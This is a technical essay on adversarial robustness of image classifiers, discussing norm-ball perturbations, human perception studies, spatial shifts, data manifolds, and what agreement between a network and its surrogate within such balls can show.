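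An L2 budget of 9 or 11 is below the largest L2 norm possible within the 8/255 L-infinity ball, but perturbations that meet this budget can still fall outside the ball. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 9 stays inside only if it is spread over more than half of the values in the image, and one concentrated on an animal's head would exceed the L-infinity limit. The researchers also made some pictures under an L-infinity limit and judged by eye that the effect was comparable to that of L2 perturbations, but they did not measure this with participants.

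The brief viewing time could have exaggerated the effect. The researchers tested this with perturbations of size 20, varying the time up to 0.8 seconds, and found about the same disruption. A researcher in a disagreement search would look at an input for much longer than that, though Bartoldson's raters had no time limit and were also fooled.

The nine-way choice is a bigger problem for judging whether the pictures are realistic. When Gaziv and colleagues started from static instead of a photograph, people picked the chosen class 70 percent of the time, more often than with photographs. Yet the researchers say these pictures were often unconvincing for some target classes. A person who sees something vaguely frog-like in the noise will press "frog", because the only alternatives are eight other animals. The 60 percent for photographs may likewise include both clear frogs and pictures that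 look only slightly like frogs, so it does not separate deceptive images from ambiguous ones.

The same method can produce ambiguous pictures on purpose. The researchers aimed some perturbations at two classes at once, such as frog and bird. The resulting pictures often combined features of both, and people were divided over which class they saw. Norm balls of this size therefore contain ambiguous pictures as well as pictures of other classes, and what a search maximises determines which it finds. A search for inputs on which two models disagree may drift towards the ambiguous pictures, because models that are otherwise alike are most likely to differ near the boundary between two classes.

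### How much meaning fits in a small change

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, gives an informal demonstration at 8/255. He attacked a model that combines predictions from 54 layers of one network, using CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes. One attack changed the model's answer from house to road, and another from sea to mountain. He showed the two pictures at a lecture in Lausanne with a few classes to choose from, and the audience chose the same classes as the model. He showed only two pictures, presumably chosen because they worked, and gives no count of the answers. Fort writes that such cases are "not infrequent" among successful attacks on this model, but he did not measure how often they occur.

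Most of his note concerns a programming error by another team, which had attacked the same kind of model in up to 20 rounds. Each round kept its perturbation within 8/255 but measured it from the previous round's result instead of the original image. The total perturbation grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255. The team acknowledged the mistake. A disagreement search that restarts from its best input so far can exceed its budget in the same way, so researchers should measure the final perturbation against the original data point before they interpret what it looks like.

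Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, approach the matter from the other side and argue that every way of sorting images into classes must be sensitive to small changes, including the way people do it. Take all possible images of n × n pixels with h colour values per pixel, and any class that contains at most half of them. They prove that, for any c above 0, the proportion of images in the class that keep their class under every change to 2 + c√h·n values is less than

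2e^(−2c²).

For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and c = 1.5, that means fewer than 2.3 percent of the images in the class are safe against changes to 584 values, or 0.4 percent of the total. The proof relies on the fact that almost all the members of a set in a space with many dimensions lie close to the set's edge. A similar theorem for L2 implies that, for 8-bit images of this size, fewer than 2.3 percent of the class are safe against changes of length 6.0.

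To apply this to people, Dai and Gifford imagine someone who looks at every possible image on a screen and either labels it or leaves it unlabelled. Nearly all possible images are static. If the person leaves at least half of all possible images unlabelled, the theorem applies to the labelled images as a single class, and a small change can remove the label from most of them. They conclude that the meaning of most meaningful images must lie in small fluctuations. They illustrate this with a line drawing of a parachute, which people can recognise when it is laid over a photograph or over static.

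The theorem is correct, but it counts every possible image equally, and photographs are a tiny share of the images that a person might label. Every photograph ever taken could be among the 2.3 percent of exceptions, so the theorem cannot show that a particular photograph has a different-looking picture close to it, which is what the experiments with people test.

The line drawing is better evidence, though mainly against the L0 norm. Suppose an outline one pixel wide and 300 pixels long changes all three colour channels by half the brightness range. It changes 900 values, or 0.6 percent of the values in a 224 × 224 image. Its L2 length is 0.5 × √900 = 15, half the budget Gaziv and colleagues used for their main results. Its L-infinity size is 0.5, sixteen times the usual budget. Dai and Gifford point out that a drawing that changes very few values can still be large in L2.

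They also conclude that if some small changes alter what people see, a vision system that agrees with people should change its answer too, so robustness to every small change is the wrong design goal. Similarly, a surrogate that gives a constant answer throughout a ball would be wrong wherever the network's answer changes in response to a real change in the picture.

### Why better networks make the problem easier to see

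It may seem odd that people are most easily misled by perturbations from the networks that are hardest to fool. A simple linear classifier helps to explain it. Suppose that pixel j is on average brighter by m in one class than at the midpoint between two classes, and darker by m in the other. A weight of size w on this pixel then adds wm to the score of the correct class. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can take away wε, so the pixel's contribution in the worst case is

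w(m − ε).

Ordinary training gives weight to any pixel with m above zero. If thousands of pixels each differ by 2/255, they add up to a reliable signal, although no person would notice it. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reverse all of these differences and leave the picture looking the same. Robust training at 8/255 drives the weights on these pixels to zero, because m − ε is negative. The classifier then relies on differences larger than 8/255, which people are more likely to see. To fool it, the attacker has to weaken or reverse features that people also use.

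Real networks are not linear, but the experiments fit this account. In the work of Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations that people ignored differed from those that changed their answers only in how the guide was trained. Under this account, an attack must also exceed the training budget to reverse the remaining features. This fits the finding that the guide trained at 3 began to affect people's choice of class at 9. However, training at a larger budget does not always increase the effect on people. For the same size of perturbation, the guide trained at 10 had less effect than the one trained at 3.

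Images that have really changed class are also easier to overlook when a network fails on most attacked images, because they are a small share of the failures. RobustBench lists the network of Mądry and colleagues at 44.04 percent robust accuracy, or 5,596 failures. Even if 727 of those images were invalid, they would be 13 percent of the failures, and the true share is probably lower because attacks can fool a weaker network without changing the picture as much. For the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the share is 28 percent. If another network reached 90 percent with the same number of invalid images, they would make up nearly three quarters of its failures.

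The result of a disagreement search depends on which of its two models is robust. If a robust network has a surrogate that is not robust, faint noise that people ignore can create a disagreement by changing only the surrogate's answer. If both are robust, the search has to change the answer of at least one robust model, which is likely to take a visible change to the image. An earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte supports this. They searched for images on which pairs of digit or CIFAR-10 classifiers disagreed, as Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) recount in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. When one classifier was robust and the other was not, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both were robust, the search tended to return images that were ambiguous in the sense used above, and people often could not recognise anything in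 them.

Reznik and colleagues wanted pictures that people could classify, so they searched through the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. Using four robust classifiers for ordinary-sized photographs, they made 1,008 pictures to which two of the classifiers confidently assigned different classes, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87 percent of the time, while each classifier predicted the answers only 49 to 51 percent of the time on the pictures it was used to make.

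The last figure is less bad than it sounds, because the two classifiers give opposite answers on every picture. A participant therefore always agrees with exactly one of them, and the average over the four classifiers has to be 50 percent whatever people see. The result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time.

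Robust networks therefore share enough with human vision to guide a search to images that people see differently from the originals, but not enough to replace human raters. If a robust network classifies the final image as a bird, researchers still need to ask people whether they see a bird.

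## Real images that norm balls leave out

The last two sections were about pictures inside a norm ball that people no longer see as the original. Norm balls can also exclude realistic inputs. If someone photographs a dog, moves the camera slightly and photographs it again, both photographs are real, but they may be very far apart in any pixel norm.

Suppose a row of 32 pixels alternates between black (0) and white (1), so that it reads 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. If the row shifts by one pixel, it reads 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A person sees the same stripes, but every pixel has changed by the maximum amount. The L-infinity distance between the two rows is 1, the L0 distance is 32 and the L2 distance is √32, or about 5.7. These are the largest distances possible between two rows of this length.

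Few photographs consist of such fine stripes, but one sharp edge is enough to make the L-infinity distance large. A one-pixel shift changes each pixel by the difference between it and its neighbour, so the distance is the largest step in brightness along the row. The shift stays within a budget of 8/255 only if no step exceeds 8 grey levels. The 31 steps in a row of 32 pixels can then add up to at most 248 levels. Pure black and pure white differ by 255 levels, so a row that contains both cannot shift by one pixel within the budget, however smooth the transition.

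Sharif and colleagues measured the distances for two 32 × 32 photographs, a dog and a horse, that had been moved slightly and still looked much the same:

| Norm | Distance from the original, at least | Largest possible | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (values changed) | 3,010 | 3,072 | |
| L2 | 15.83 | 55.43 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | 0.87 | 1 | 0.031 |

The L2 distance is about 32 times the usual budget and the L-infinity distance about 28 times.

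### Small shifts and rotations

The two photographs come from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, in which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested whether such movements change a network's answer. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10 percent of the image's width, or 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image they tried all 775 combinations of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, and counted the network as correct only if it classified every version correctly.

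| Network | Original images | One random movement | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, robust | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |

L-infinity training did little or nothing to protect the robust networks here. With shifts alone, the robust MNIST network scored 34 percent and the ordinary one 90 percent.

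Some of these pictures are not fully realistic. A tilt of 30 degrees is easy to see, so the larger rotations preserve the label but are distinguishable from the original. Shifts alone are less conspicuous, and they lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93 to 66 percent. The researchers also filled the gaps at the edges with black, which would not appear in an ordinary photograph. To check whether the black fill or the cropping explained the errors, they trained and tested networks on photographs with a wide black border, so that no part of the picture was lost. The worst movement still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92 to 7 percent.

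Larger networks had the same weakness years later. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Their shifts imitated a slight turn of the camera, which brings new content into view at one edge. A one-pixel shift significantly changed the output for about 40 percent of test images. Some networks are robust by design to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other, but a realistic one-pixel shift still fooled them 11 percent of the time.

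Neither study compared a network with a surrogate. But if a network's output depends on the dog's position in the image, a faithful surrogate's output has to change at the same positions. Comparing the network and the surrogate inside norm balls cannot test this.

Researchers searching for shifted images on which two models disagree need a different method from the gradient steps used inside a norm ball. Engstrom and colleagues found that 200 gradient steps left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at 63 percent accuracy, while trying ten random movements brought it down to 20 percent. The error rises and falls many times as the image turns, so gradient steps get stuck. Only three numbers vary, so running both models on a grid of all 775 versions of a photograph takes little compute. This search also works for surrogates without gradients, such as decision trees, but it doesn't prove anything about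 movements between the grid points.

### Distances between real images

A shifted copy still comes from a known photograph, but a surrogate should also match the network on new photographs. A ball-based comparison covers only the new photographs that fall inside the balls around known ones.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the L-infinity distance from each test image to the nearest training image of a different class. They repeated the measurement after giving every image a random label. With ten possible labels, the nearest training image has a different random label about nine times out of ten, so the second measurement usually gives the distance to the nearest training image of any class.

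| L-infinity distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual budget | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| To another class, smallest | 0.812 | 0.220 |
| To another class, average | 0.990 | 0.479 |
| Random labels, smallest | 0.290 | 0.098 |
| Random labels, average | 0.904 | 0.475 |

The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test photograph to its nearest training photograph is about 15 times the budget, and the smallest distance in the random-label test is three times the budget. On MNIST, the average distance is also three times the budget, but the smallest is just under the budget of 0.3, so at least one test digit falls inside a norm ball.

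Yang and colleagues studied whether a network can be both robust and accurate. They prove that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier gives every input within r of an image that image's correct label. In MNIST, training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them never overlap, but people read some digits altered within that budget as other digits. Wide gaps between the images in a data set therefore do not show that no meaningful images lie in those gaps. The researchers note that they measured data sets and cannot determine the underlying distribution.

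L-infinity is also a crude way to compare whole pictures, because it depends only on the one value that differs most. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) used L2 to measure the distance between classes because it found that L-infinity distances between examples were always very close to 1. On CIFAR-10, the nearest training photograph of any class is on average hardly closer than the nearest one of another class. A distance of 0.475 therefore shows little about how different two photographs look, though it does show that neither is in the other's ball.

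### Covering unseen digits with activation patterns

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) drew a similar conclusion about proofs of correctness in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. The largest MNIST radius in the 2021 verification competition was 0.05, and they found that no two images of the same digit are within that distance of each other.

Larger balls would not solve the problem. In one of their examples, a test image of a 1 is 0.53 away from the nearest training image, but altering that training image by only 0.2 makes the network answer 8. Any ball around the training image large enough to reach the test image would contain this error, so no one can prove the network correct in it. They report that balls around training images in which the network can be proved correct cover 0 percent of test images.

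A proof that a surrogate agrees with the network doesn't have this limit, because both can output 8. It has other limits, though, since the certified MNIST circuits described earlier already contained most of the network at a radius of 0.05.

Geng and colleagues propose to define a region by what happens inside the network instead of by distance in pixels. For each digit, they find an activation pattern as follows:

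1. Run all training images of the digit through the network and record which neurons are on (have a positive output) for each image.
2. Choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99. If a neuron is on for at least 99 percent of the images, require it to be on. If it is on for at most 1 percent, require it to be off.
3. Leave all other neurons free.

The region consists of every possible input that meets these requirements, wherever it lies in pixel space. Lowering δ adds requirements and so shrinks the region. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives the coverage of the 10,000 test images:

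| Threshold δ | Test images that fit their own digit's pattern | Cases of an image fitting another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 97.5% | 208 |
| 0.99 | 78.2% | 24 |
| 0.95 | 29.2% | 1 |
| 0.90 | 7.8% | 0 |

For the digit 1 at a threshold of 0.99, they proved that the network classifies every input in the region as a 1. The region contains 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 percent, and no test images of other digits.

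This is a large improvement on 0 percent, but only for one easy digit. On CIFAR-10, no pattern exists at a threshold of 1, so the researchers used stricter patterns, with thresholds from 0.99 down to 0.90. They proved robustness only for inputs that fit such a pattern and also lie in a ball around a photograph. Even for the digit 1, the definition doesn't exclude static that happens to activate the right neurons. The region includes many more realistic inputs than the balls do, and possibly many more unrealistic ones.

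A surrogate that always outputs 1 would match the network's class throughout this region, so researchers who use activation patterns to check a surrogate would have to compare the scores.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarged the provable region by removing requirements that the proof does not need. They illustrate the gain with the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, for which one can draw the whole set of encounters where the advice is a weak left turn. Balls around three reference points covered 4 percent of this set. A pattern learned from the same three points covered 11 percent, and one learned from the whole set covered 26 percent. Removing unnecessary requirements raised this to 32 percent, so the provable region still missed about two thirds of the cases even with every example available.

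### Attackers and the minimum test

Gilmer and colleagues found that attackers mostly have easier options than making small changes to an image. They examined the usual examples given by researchers who defend small balls on the grounds that attackers must keep changes small to escape notice. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers create their images from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs until the system gets one wrong. This works against any system that makes errors, and many robust networks make more errors on ordinary images than the networks they would replace.

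Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its L-infinity budget. Altering only the background around each digit reduced the network's accuracy to zero. When they drew lines across digits at random, they typically needed six attempts to find an error. People can still read the digits in both cases. Borji adds that nobody checks each image in a system that handles millions, so an attacker has little reason to hide the change.

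Defenders of the norm ball mainly reply that it is a minimum test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that it is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. But they argue that a network that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, and that a precise set of allowed changes makes claims about robustness testable. (Goodfellow is an author of both this paper and the one by Gilmer and colleagues.) *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the leaderboard, likewise calls robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, call such robustness a minimal requirement and argue that nobody can write down a formal definition of "similar in meaning" to replace the norm ball.

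The reply is convincing when the attacker controls every pixel, because an attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a network that fails the easier test also fails the harder one. The argument from precision is weaker, because shifts and rotations are just as easy to define. Passing the minimum test may also be little evidence of how a network will do on the next one, as the robust MNIST network's 1.2 percent shows.

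A norm ball is a minimum test for a surrogate only if the surrogate should handle every input in the ball. A claim about photographs from ordinary cameras does not extend to finely tuned noise.

### What agreement in every ball can support

Suppose researchers prove that a surrogate and a network agree in balls of radius 8/255 around all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. Measurements by Yang and colleagues give a rough estimate of how many new photographs these balls would contain. For about 9,000 of the 10,000 test photographs, the random-label measurement gives the true distance to the nearest training photograph. That distance is always at least 0.098, so none of these 9,000 photographs is in any of the balls. If they are a fair sample of new photographs, we can be 95 percent confident that the balls would contain fewer than one new photograph in 3,000.

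The proof would therefore hold even if the surrogate differed from the network on more than 99.9 percent of new photographs. So much disagreement is very unlikely in practice, because researchers fit surrogates to the network's behaviour, and a good fit usually carries over to similar inputs. But researchers have to test the surrogate on new photographs to confirm this, since the balls contain almost none.

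Teuber and colleagues use larger regions instead of small ones around chosen points. Larger regions could cover more new inputs but might also include more unrealistic ones. For a claim about the data distribution, a random sample is simpler and much stronger evidence. If a surrogate and a network agree on all 3,000 new photographs drawn at random from the distribution, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 photographs from it.

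## Where the points of a norm ball lie relative to the data distribution

Testing a surrogate on a random sample of new photographs uses inputs that the data source produces. A search inside a norm ball instead tests it on inputs close to one photograph, which a camera may or may not be able to produce. Whether it could depends on the directions in which real photographs vary and the directions the search takes.

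### The data manifold

A 32 × 32 colour image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and almost every point in that space looks like static. Real images vary in far fewer ways, such as when an object turns, the light changes or the camera moves. According to the manifold hypothesis, they lie on or near a curved surface with few dimensions, the data manifold. The local intrinsic dimension at an image, written m here, is the number of independent directions in which one can move from the image and stay on the surface.

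This number determines how quickly a ball runs out of real images as it shrinks. Let P(r) be the probability that a new image falls within distance r of the image x. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the relation

m = lim d log P(r) / d log r, as r goes to 0,

so for small r, P(r) shrinks roughly like rᵐ. If m is 30, halving the radius divides the probability by 2³⁰, or about a billion. This helps to explain why the usual balls around training photographs contain almost no new ones.

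Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated the intrinsic dimension m of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. They got 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours they used. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs while varying only 10 of the image generator's inputs, and got estimates of around 10.

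Diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise, give much higher estimates. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved that when the noise is faint, the correction such a model learns points towards the manifold. The corrections around an image therefore span the directions that lead off the manifold, and the number of remaining directions is its dimension. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, while Pope and colleagues estimated 7 to 13 for MNIST as a whole. Nobody knows the true value for natural images, and Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, found that their own diffusion-based estimates changed with the design of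 the network.

Images may not lie on a surface, or manifold, at all. Camera sensors add a little noise to every pixel, and this noise varies independently across all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. At small enough scales, real photographs therefore vary in every direction, and at still smaller scales, 8-bit images are separate points on a grid. A surface describes the data only at distances well above the noise, and the radius of a small norm ball is not always that large. For example, random noise of 2.3 grey levels per value has an L2 length of 0.5, the usual CIFAR-10 budget. Pope and colleagues write that one cannot be sure a data set resembles points on or near a manifold. The discussion below treats the manifold as a model of the data.

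### A random step away from a photograph

Suppose that real images vary in 30 of the 3,072 directions around a photograph, and that the surface is nearly flat across the ball. A perturbation then has one part along the data and another part that leads off it. If its direction is random, each of the 3,072 directions gets the same share of its squared length on average, so

- the part along the data has 30/3,072 = 0.98 percent of the squared length, or √0.0098 = 0.099 of the length;
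- the part off the data has √(1 − 0.0098) = 0.995 of the length.

The two lengths add up to more than 1 because they are the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. For most random directions, the share along the data is between 0.5 and 1.5 percent.

The uncertainty about m, the number of data directions, hardly affects the conclusion. If m were 300 instead of 30, a random perturbation would still move a point off the data by 95% of the perturbation's length.

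A point drawn uniformly from an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255 is typically at an L2 distance of 1.0 from the original photograph. The component of that displacement in directions along which the data vary has a length of only about 0.1, or less than half a grey level per pixel value if spread evenly. Nearly every point in the ball is therefore the original photograph plus noise, with almost no change in the object's orientation or the lighting.

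Whether such a point is realistic depends on how strictly one defines the manifold. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) notes that a data point with random noise added generally lies outside the support of the data distribution, the set of inputs that can occur. By that standard, every typical point in the ball is impossible. But the noise here has a typical size of 4.6 grey levels, and a camera in poor light can produce similar noise. If the data source includes such cameras, a typical point in the ball is a plausible, slightly grainy photograph.

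### Searched and random perturbations

However, a search returns an atypical point. In the linear example from the start, the difference between network and surrogate has n = 3,072 weights of equal size. Changes of random sign typically have only 1/√n, or about 1/55, of the worst perturbation's effect, so the worst case is about 55 standard deviations from the mean effect of such changes.

To reverse a decision that flips at a gap of 0.5, random signs would have to produce a result nearly 29 standard deviations from zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, puts the probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁹. No practical number of photographs with camera noise of that size would reveal the fault, but a gradient search finds it in one step. The random and gradient perturbations both change every value by exactly 8/255, so a budget that allows one also allows the other.

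The factor of 55 depends on the weights being equal in size. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, worked out how much larger random noise must be than the worst perturbation to change a linear classifier's answer. For L-infinity noise, the factor is of the order of

(sum of the absolute weights) / (Euclidean length of the weights).

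This ratio is √n when the weights are equal, about 0.8 √n (44 here) when they are drawn at random, and 1 when only one pixel has any weight. In the last case, where the surrogate misreads a single pixel, camera noise reveals the disagreement about as readily as a search does. A search has a much larger advantage over noise when the surrogate is slightly wrong about thousands of pixels.

Real networks behave much like linear ones in this respect. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) also studied a case between random noise and a full search, looking for the shortest L2 perturbation within k random directions out of n. Their theory predicts that this perturbation is √(n/k) times as long as the shortest one overall. They tested four image networks on 1,000 images each, using one direction in a hundred, for which the predicted factor is 10. The measured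 averages were 4 to 10 percent higher.

For 30 random directions out of 3,072, the factor is also about 10. The data directions have a special relation to the network because it learned from data that vary along them. Without that relation, a search that stayed on the manifold would need ten times the usual budget.

### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples lie from the data manifold. To do this, they built FONTS, a data set with a known manifold. It consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random. For an adversarial example, they kept the original letter and typeface fixed and searched over the transformations for the closest image that this process could have produced.

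For EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters, they had to approximate. They took the original image's 50 nearest neighbours, treated the differences between these and the image as the directions of the data, and used least squares to find the nearest point in the flat space spanned by those directions.

The attack had an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and stopped as soon as the network's prediction changed. On FONTS, the image on the manifold closest to the adversarial example was almost always the original letter, so the distance to the manifold was nearly the full length of the perturbation. The EMNIST results were similar. Stutz and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples leave the manifold in an almost orthogonal direction.

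A purely random perturbation would also end far from the manifold, because the images have 784 pixels and the FONTS transformations have only six parameters. By the calculation above, its distance from such a surface would be 0.996 of its length, and its distance from a flat 50-dimensional space would be 0.97 of its length. The measurement shows that these adversarial examples are off the manifold, but not that the attack avoids the manifold any more than a random perturbation would.

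They also argue on theoretical grounds that a well-trained network has almost the same low loss everywhere on the manifold near an image. If the loss doesn't change along the manifold, its gradient has no component in those directions, so an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold at a right angle.

The same argument applies to a search for inputs where a network f and its surrogate g disagree. Researchers fit the surrogate to match the network on real data. Where the fit is good, f − g is close to zero along the manifold, and its gradient points away from the manifold. The better the surrogate fits real images, the more directly the search moves away from them. A poor surrogate still differs from the network on real data, so the search can find some disagreement without leaving the manifold.

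Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples on the manifold. They trained one network to encode each image as a short list of numbers and another to decode the list into an image. They then searched for a small change to the numbers, instead of the pixels, that made the classifier fail. Such examples exist, but they were much harder to find. The changes also made sense to a viewer. For example, an 8 lost its tail, and a pullover lost its collar.

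Like test error, the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell as the number of training images rose from 250 to 40,000. With ordinary training, the success rate of attacks on pixels hardly changed. The study did not test surrogates, but if they behave the same way, fitting one to more real images would remove its on-manifold disagreements and leave those inside the norm ball largely unchanged.

The quality of the decoder limits how well the method works. Stutz and colleagues admit that most of their on-manifold examples for photographs of faces were not very realistic. They also used a separate decoder for each class, because with a single decoder the search could turn one character into another.

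### The set of images a network assigns to a class

Another approach is to measure how many images a network classifies as, say, a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90 percent probability. They sample it by starting from uniform random noise and following the gradient of the class probability until it passes 90 percent.

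They measure the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. The second measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high.

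| CIFAR-10, average over classes | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real images of a class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Network with ordinary training | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

The gap between the first two rows is called "exponential misalignment" because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. The gap persists for larger images. For CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions, the set had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of 150,528, and it was just as large for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

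Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions must come close to every image, which would explain why adversarial examples are so easy to find. They illustrate this with a toy model, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, and both its centre and the test point are random points of the unit cube. The expected squared distance between them is roughly

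(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions that the ellipsoid lacks. Each of them adds 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the square of the distance by which the point lies outside the ellipsoid in the directions that it does have.

With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance is about 500 when d is small and falls to about 50 in their simulation when d reaches 3,072. The formula gives only 11 at that point because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, which ignores how far the point sticks out along the short axes. But a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, and the corners of the 8/255 ball are only 1.74 from its center. The toy model shows why the set gets closer as d increases, but the set is still too far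 away to explain attacks at the usual budget.

Real networks provide better evidence. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension that lay farther from random static. For most networks, the sampled images looked like noise. The static sometimes turned into a recognisable horse, dog or deer, but only in the most robust networks and only for the classes with the lowest dimensions.

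Strictly, the set of images to which a network gives more than 90 percent probability of "cat" has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. This is because a network's probabilities change continuously, so around any image with 95 percent probability there is a small region in which all images exceed 90 percent. The participation ratio describes the spread of the samples, which begin as static that varies equally in every direction. If a tiny change to the static is enough for an ordinary network to give 90 percent to "cat", the samples stay near their starting points and keep nearly all of that spread. Part of the link between dimension and distance therefore results from how the samples are generated.

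This objection does not affect the finding that matters for surrogates, which is that an ordinary network is confident about images that are almost pure noise, and that such images lie close to almost any starting point. This supports the earlier point that a confidence threshold, as in δ-top-1 equivalence, does not rule out unrealistic inputs.

### Keeping the budget and adding realism

In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) keep the norm ball but try to hold the search near the data manifold. They want adversarial examples made on one network to also fool others whose weights the attacker doesn't know. They argue that the decision boundaries of different networks roughly coincide near real images and diverge away from them. An ordinary attack drifts off the manifold and exploits quirks of the one network it was computed on.

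At each step they replace the current image z with an anchored image u, the point in the ball that minimises

Ψ(u, z) + R(u),

where Ψ measures how far u is from z and R is a penalty for leaving the manifold. They then compute the gradient for the anchored image. The method made attacks transfer better in tests with 12 target networks and 28 attack configurations.

A disagreement search has the opposite aim, to find inputs on which two models differ. If Liu and colleagues are right about the boundaries, an unrestricted search will end up at inputs on which any two models differ, even if the surrogate describes the network well on real images. An anchored search would find fewer disagreements, but they would be stronger evidence that the surrogate describes the network poorly on realistic images. Researchers would have to compare the two models on the anchored image, because the image before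 anchoring can still contain the noise.

R is the weak point, because nobody has a formula for distance to the manifold. Liu and colleagues say that their practical versions do not solve the minimisation exactly. The versions that need little compute shrink and enlarge the image or reduce the number of grey levels, which removes fine noise but leaves smooth, unnatural patterns.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) describe an ideal filter as one that pushes an altered image back towards the manifold. Their results give some reason to doubt simple filters. When they trained and tested a CIFAR-10 network with a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its edges, accuracy under an L-infinity attack rose only from 0.2 to 1.0 percent. Adding random noise to the input instead raised accuracy to 25.5 percent, and adding noise before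 the filter raised it to 36.5 percent.

Stronger anchors use a diffusion model, which takes more computation. But if a penalty were based on such a model's probability density, maximising that density would move the search away from real photographs. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) found that these models assign the highest density to cartoon-like or blurry images. Real photographs contain detail, which makes each one less probable.

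A perfect anchor would make the search more realistic, but it would not enlarge the ball. The points that lie both in the ball and on the manifold are near-copies of one photograph, with a slightly different angle or exposure, so the search would cover no more of the data.

### Why disagreements off the manifold can matter

The argument for taking off-manifold disagreements seriously is that they show the two models are different functions, even if no real image will ever reveal it. The geometry strengthens this argument. If the difference f − g is linear and its weights are orthogonal to all 30 data directions, it is constant on a flat manifold. There are 3,042 independent ways to choose such weights. In each case, a surrogate that matches the network on one real image matches it on all of them, so no amount of real data would show that the surrogate's weights are wrong.

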